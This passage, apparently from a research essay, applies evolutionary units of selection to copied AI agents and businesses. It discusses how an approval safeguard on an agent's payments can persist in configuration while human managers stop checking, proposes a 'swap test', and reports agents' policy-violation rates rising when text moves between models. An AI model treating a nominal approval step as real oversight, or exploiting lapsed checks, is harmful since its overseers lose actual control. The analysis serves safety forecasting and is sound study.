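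No society has such a rule, and human generations take decades, while popular open models change in months. The idea therefore adds little to forecasts about open-weight agents over the next few years.

Businesses are a nearer possibility. They compete, but they don't normally have offspring. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that this could change if a company stored its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system. Someone could then copy the system elsewhere and recruit new people to work with it. The market would select among combinations of business and AI, and within each combination, staff who followed the system's routines would have an advantage. Rainey compares the possible result to mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria but now do essential work inside cells that other genes largely control.

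The choice of unit can change predictions about whether a safeguard survives. Suppose a business's AI agent needs a manager's approval for large payments. A copy of the agent's configuration would include the approval step, so an observer who tracked only the software would conclude that the safeguard had survived. But if successful branches tend to keep managers who rarely object, the step could remain even though managers had stopped checking payments. Researchers could detect this with the swap test, by putting experienced, independent managers in some branches and counting how many payments they refuse.

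Even if a combination reproduced as a unit, it might not think as one. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats reproduction and cognition as separate questions and asks what further organisation would turn such a combination into a single mind. Forecasts of what spreads don't depend on the answer.

### When the choice of unit is only a description

If people always copy every part of an agent together, predictions about safety don't depend on which part is treated as the unit. Suppose 60 of 100 agents have both careful text and careful weights, and the other 40 have neither. Each careful agent leaves 1.2 copies on average, and each of the others leaves 1.0. After one round, 72 of 112 agents are careful, or 64%, whether an observer counts texts or weights.

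The counts of careful text and careful weights diverge once people copy the two separately. If operators copy the text but choose models at random, and 60% of the models are careful, the share with careful text rises to 64% after one round and about 90% after ten, while the share with careful weights stays at 60%. A forecast of safe conduct after ten rounds could therefore be about 90% if the text controls conduct, or 60% if the weights do, and only a swap test can show which is right.

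Once a round is over, the Price equation fits the results exactly, whichever parts the observer regards as inherited, so it can't settle which unit to use by itself. Forecasting the next round is harder because it requires knowing how many copies each variant will leave, and how closely those copies will resemble their parents, under conditions that may have changed.

A change of model is one such condition. A company that runs a thousand identical agents on GLM-5.3 Flash and copies each of them whole does not need to decide whether the weights, the text or the whole configuration is the unit. If the company later moves the same text to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kang and colleagues' results suggest that compliance would hardly change, so the choice of unit would still make little difference. If its agents had started on Gemma, the same move would roughly double the rate of violations, from 2.9%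 to 5.5%, and a forecast based on the text alone would have missed the increase.
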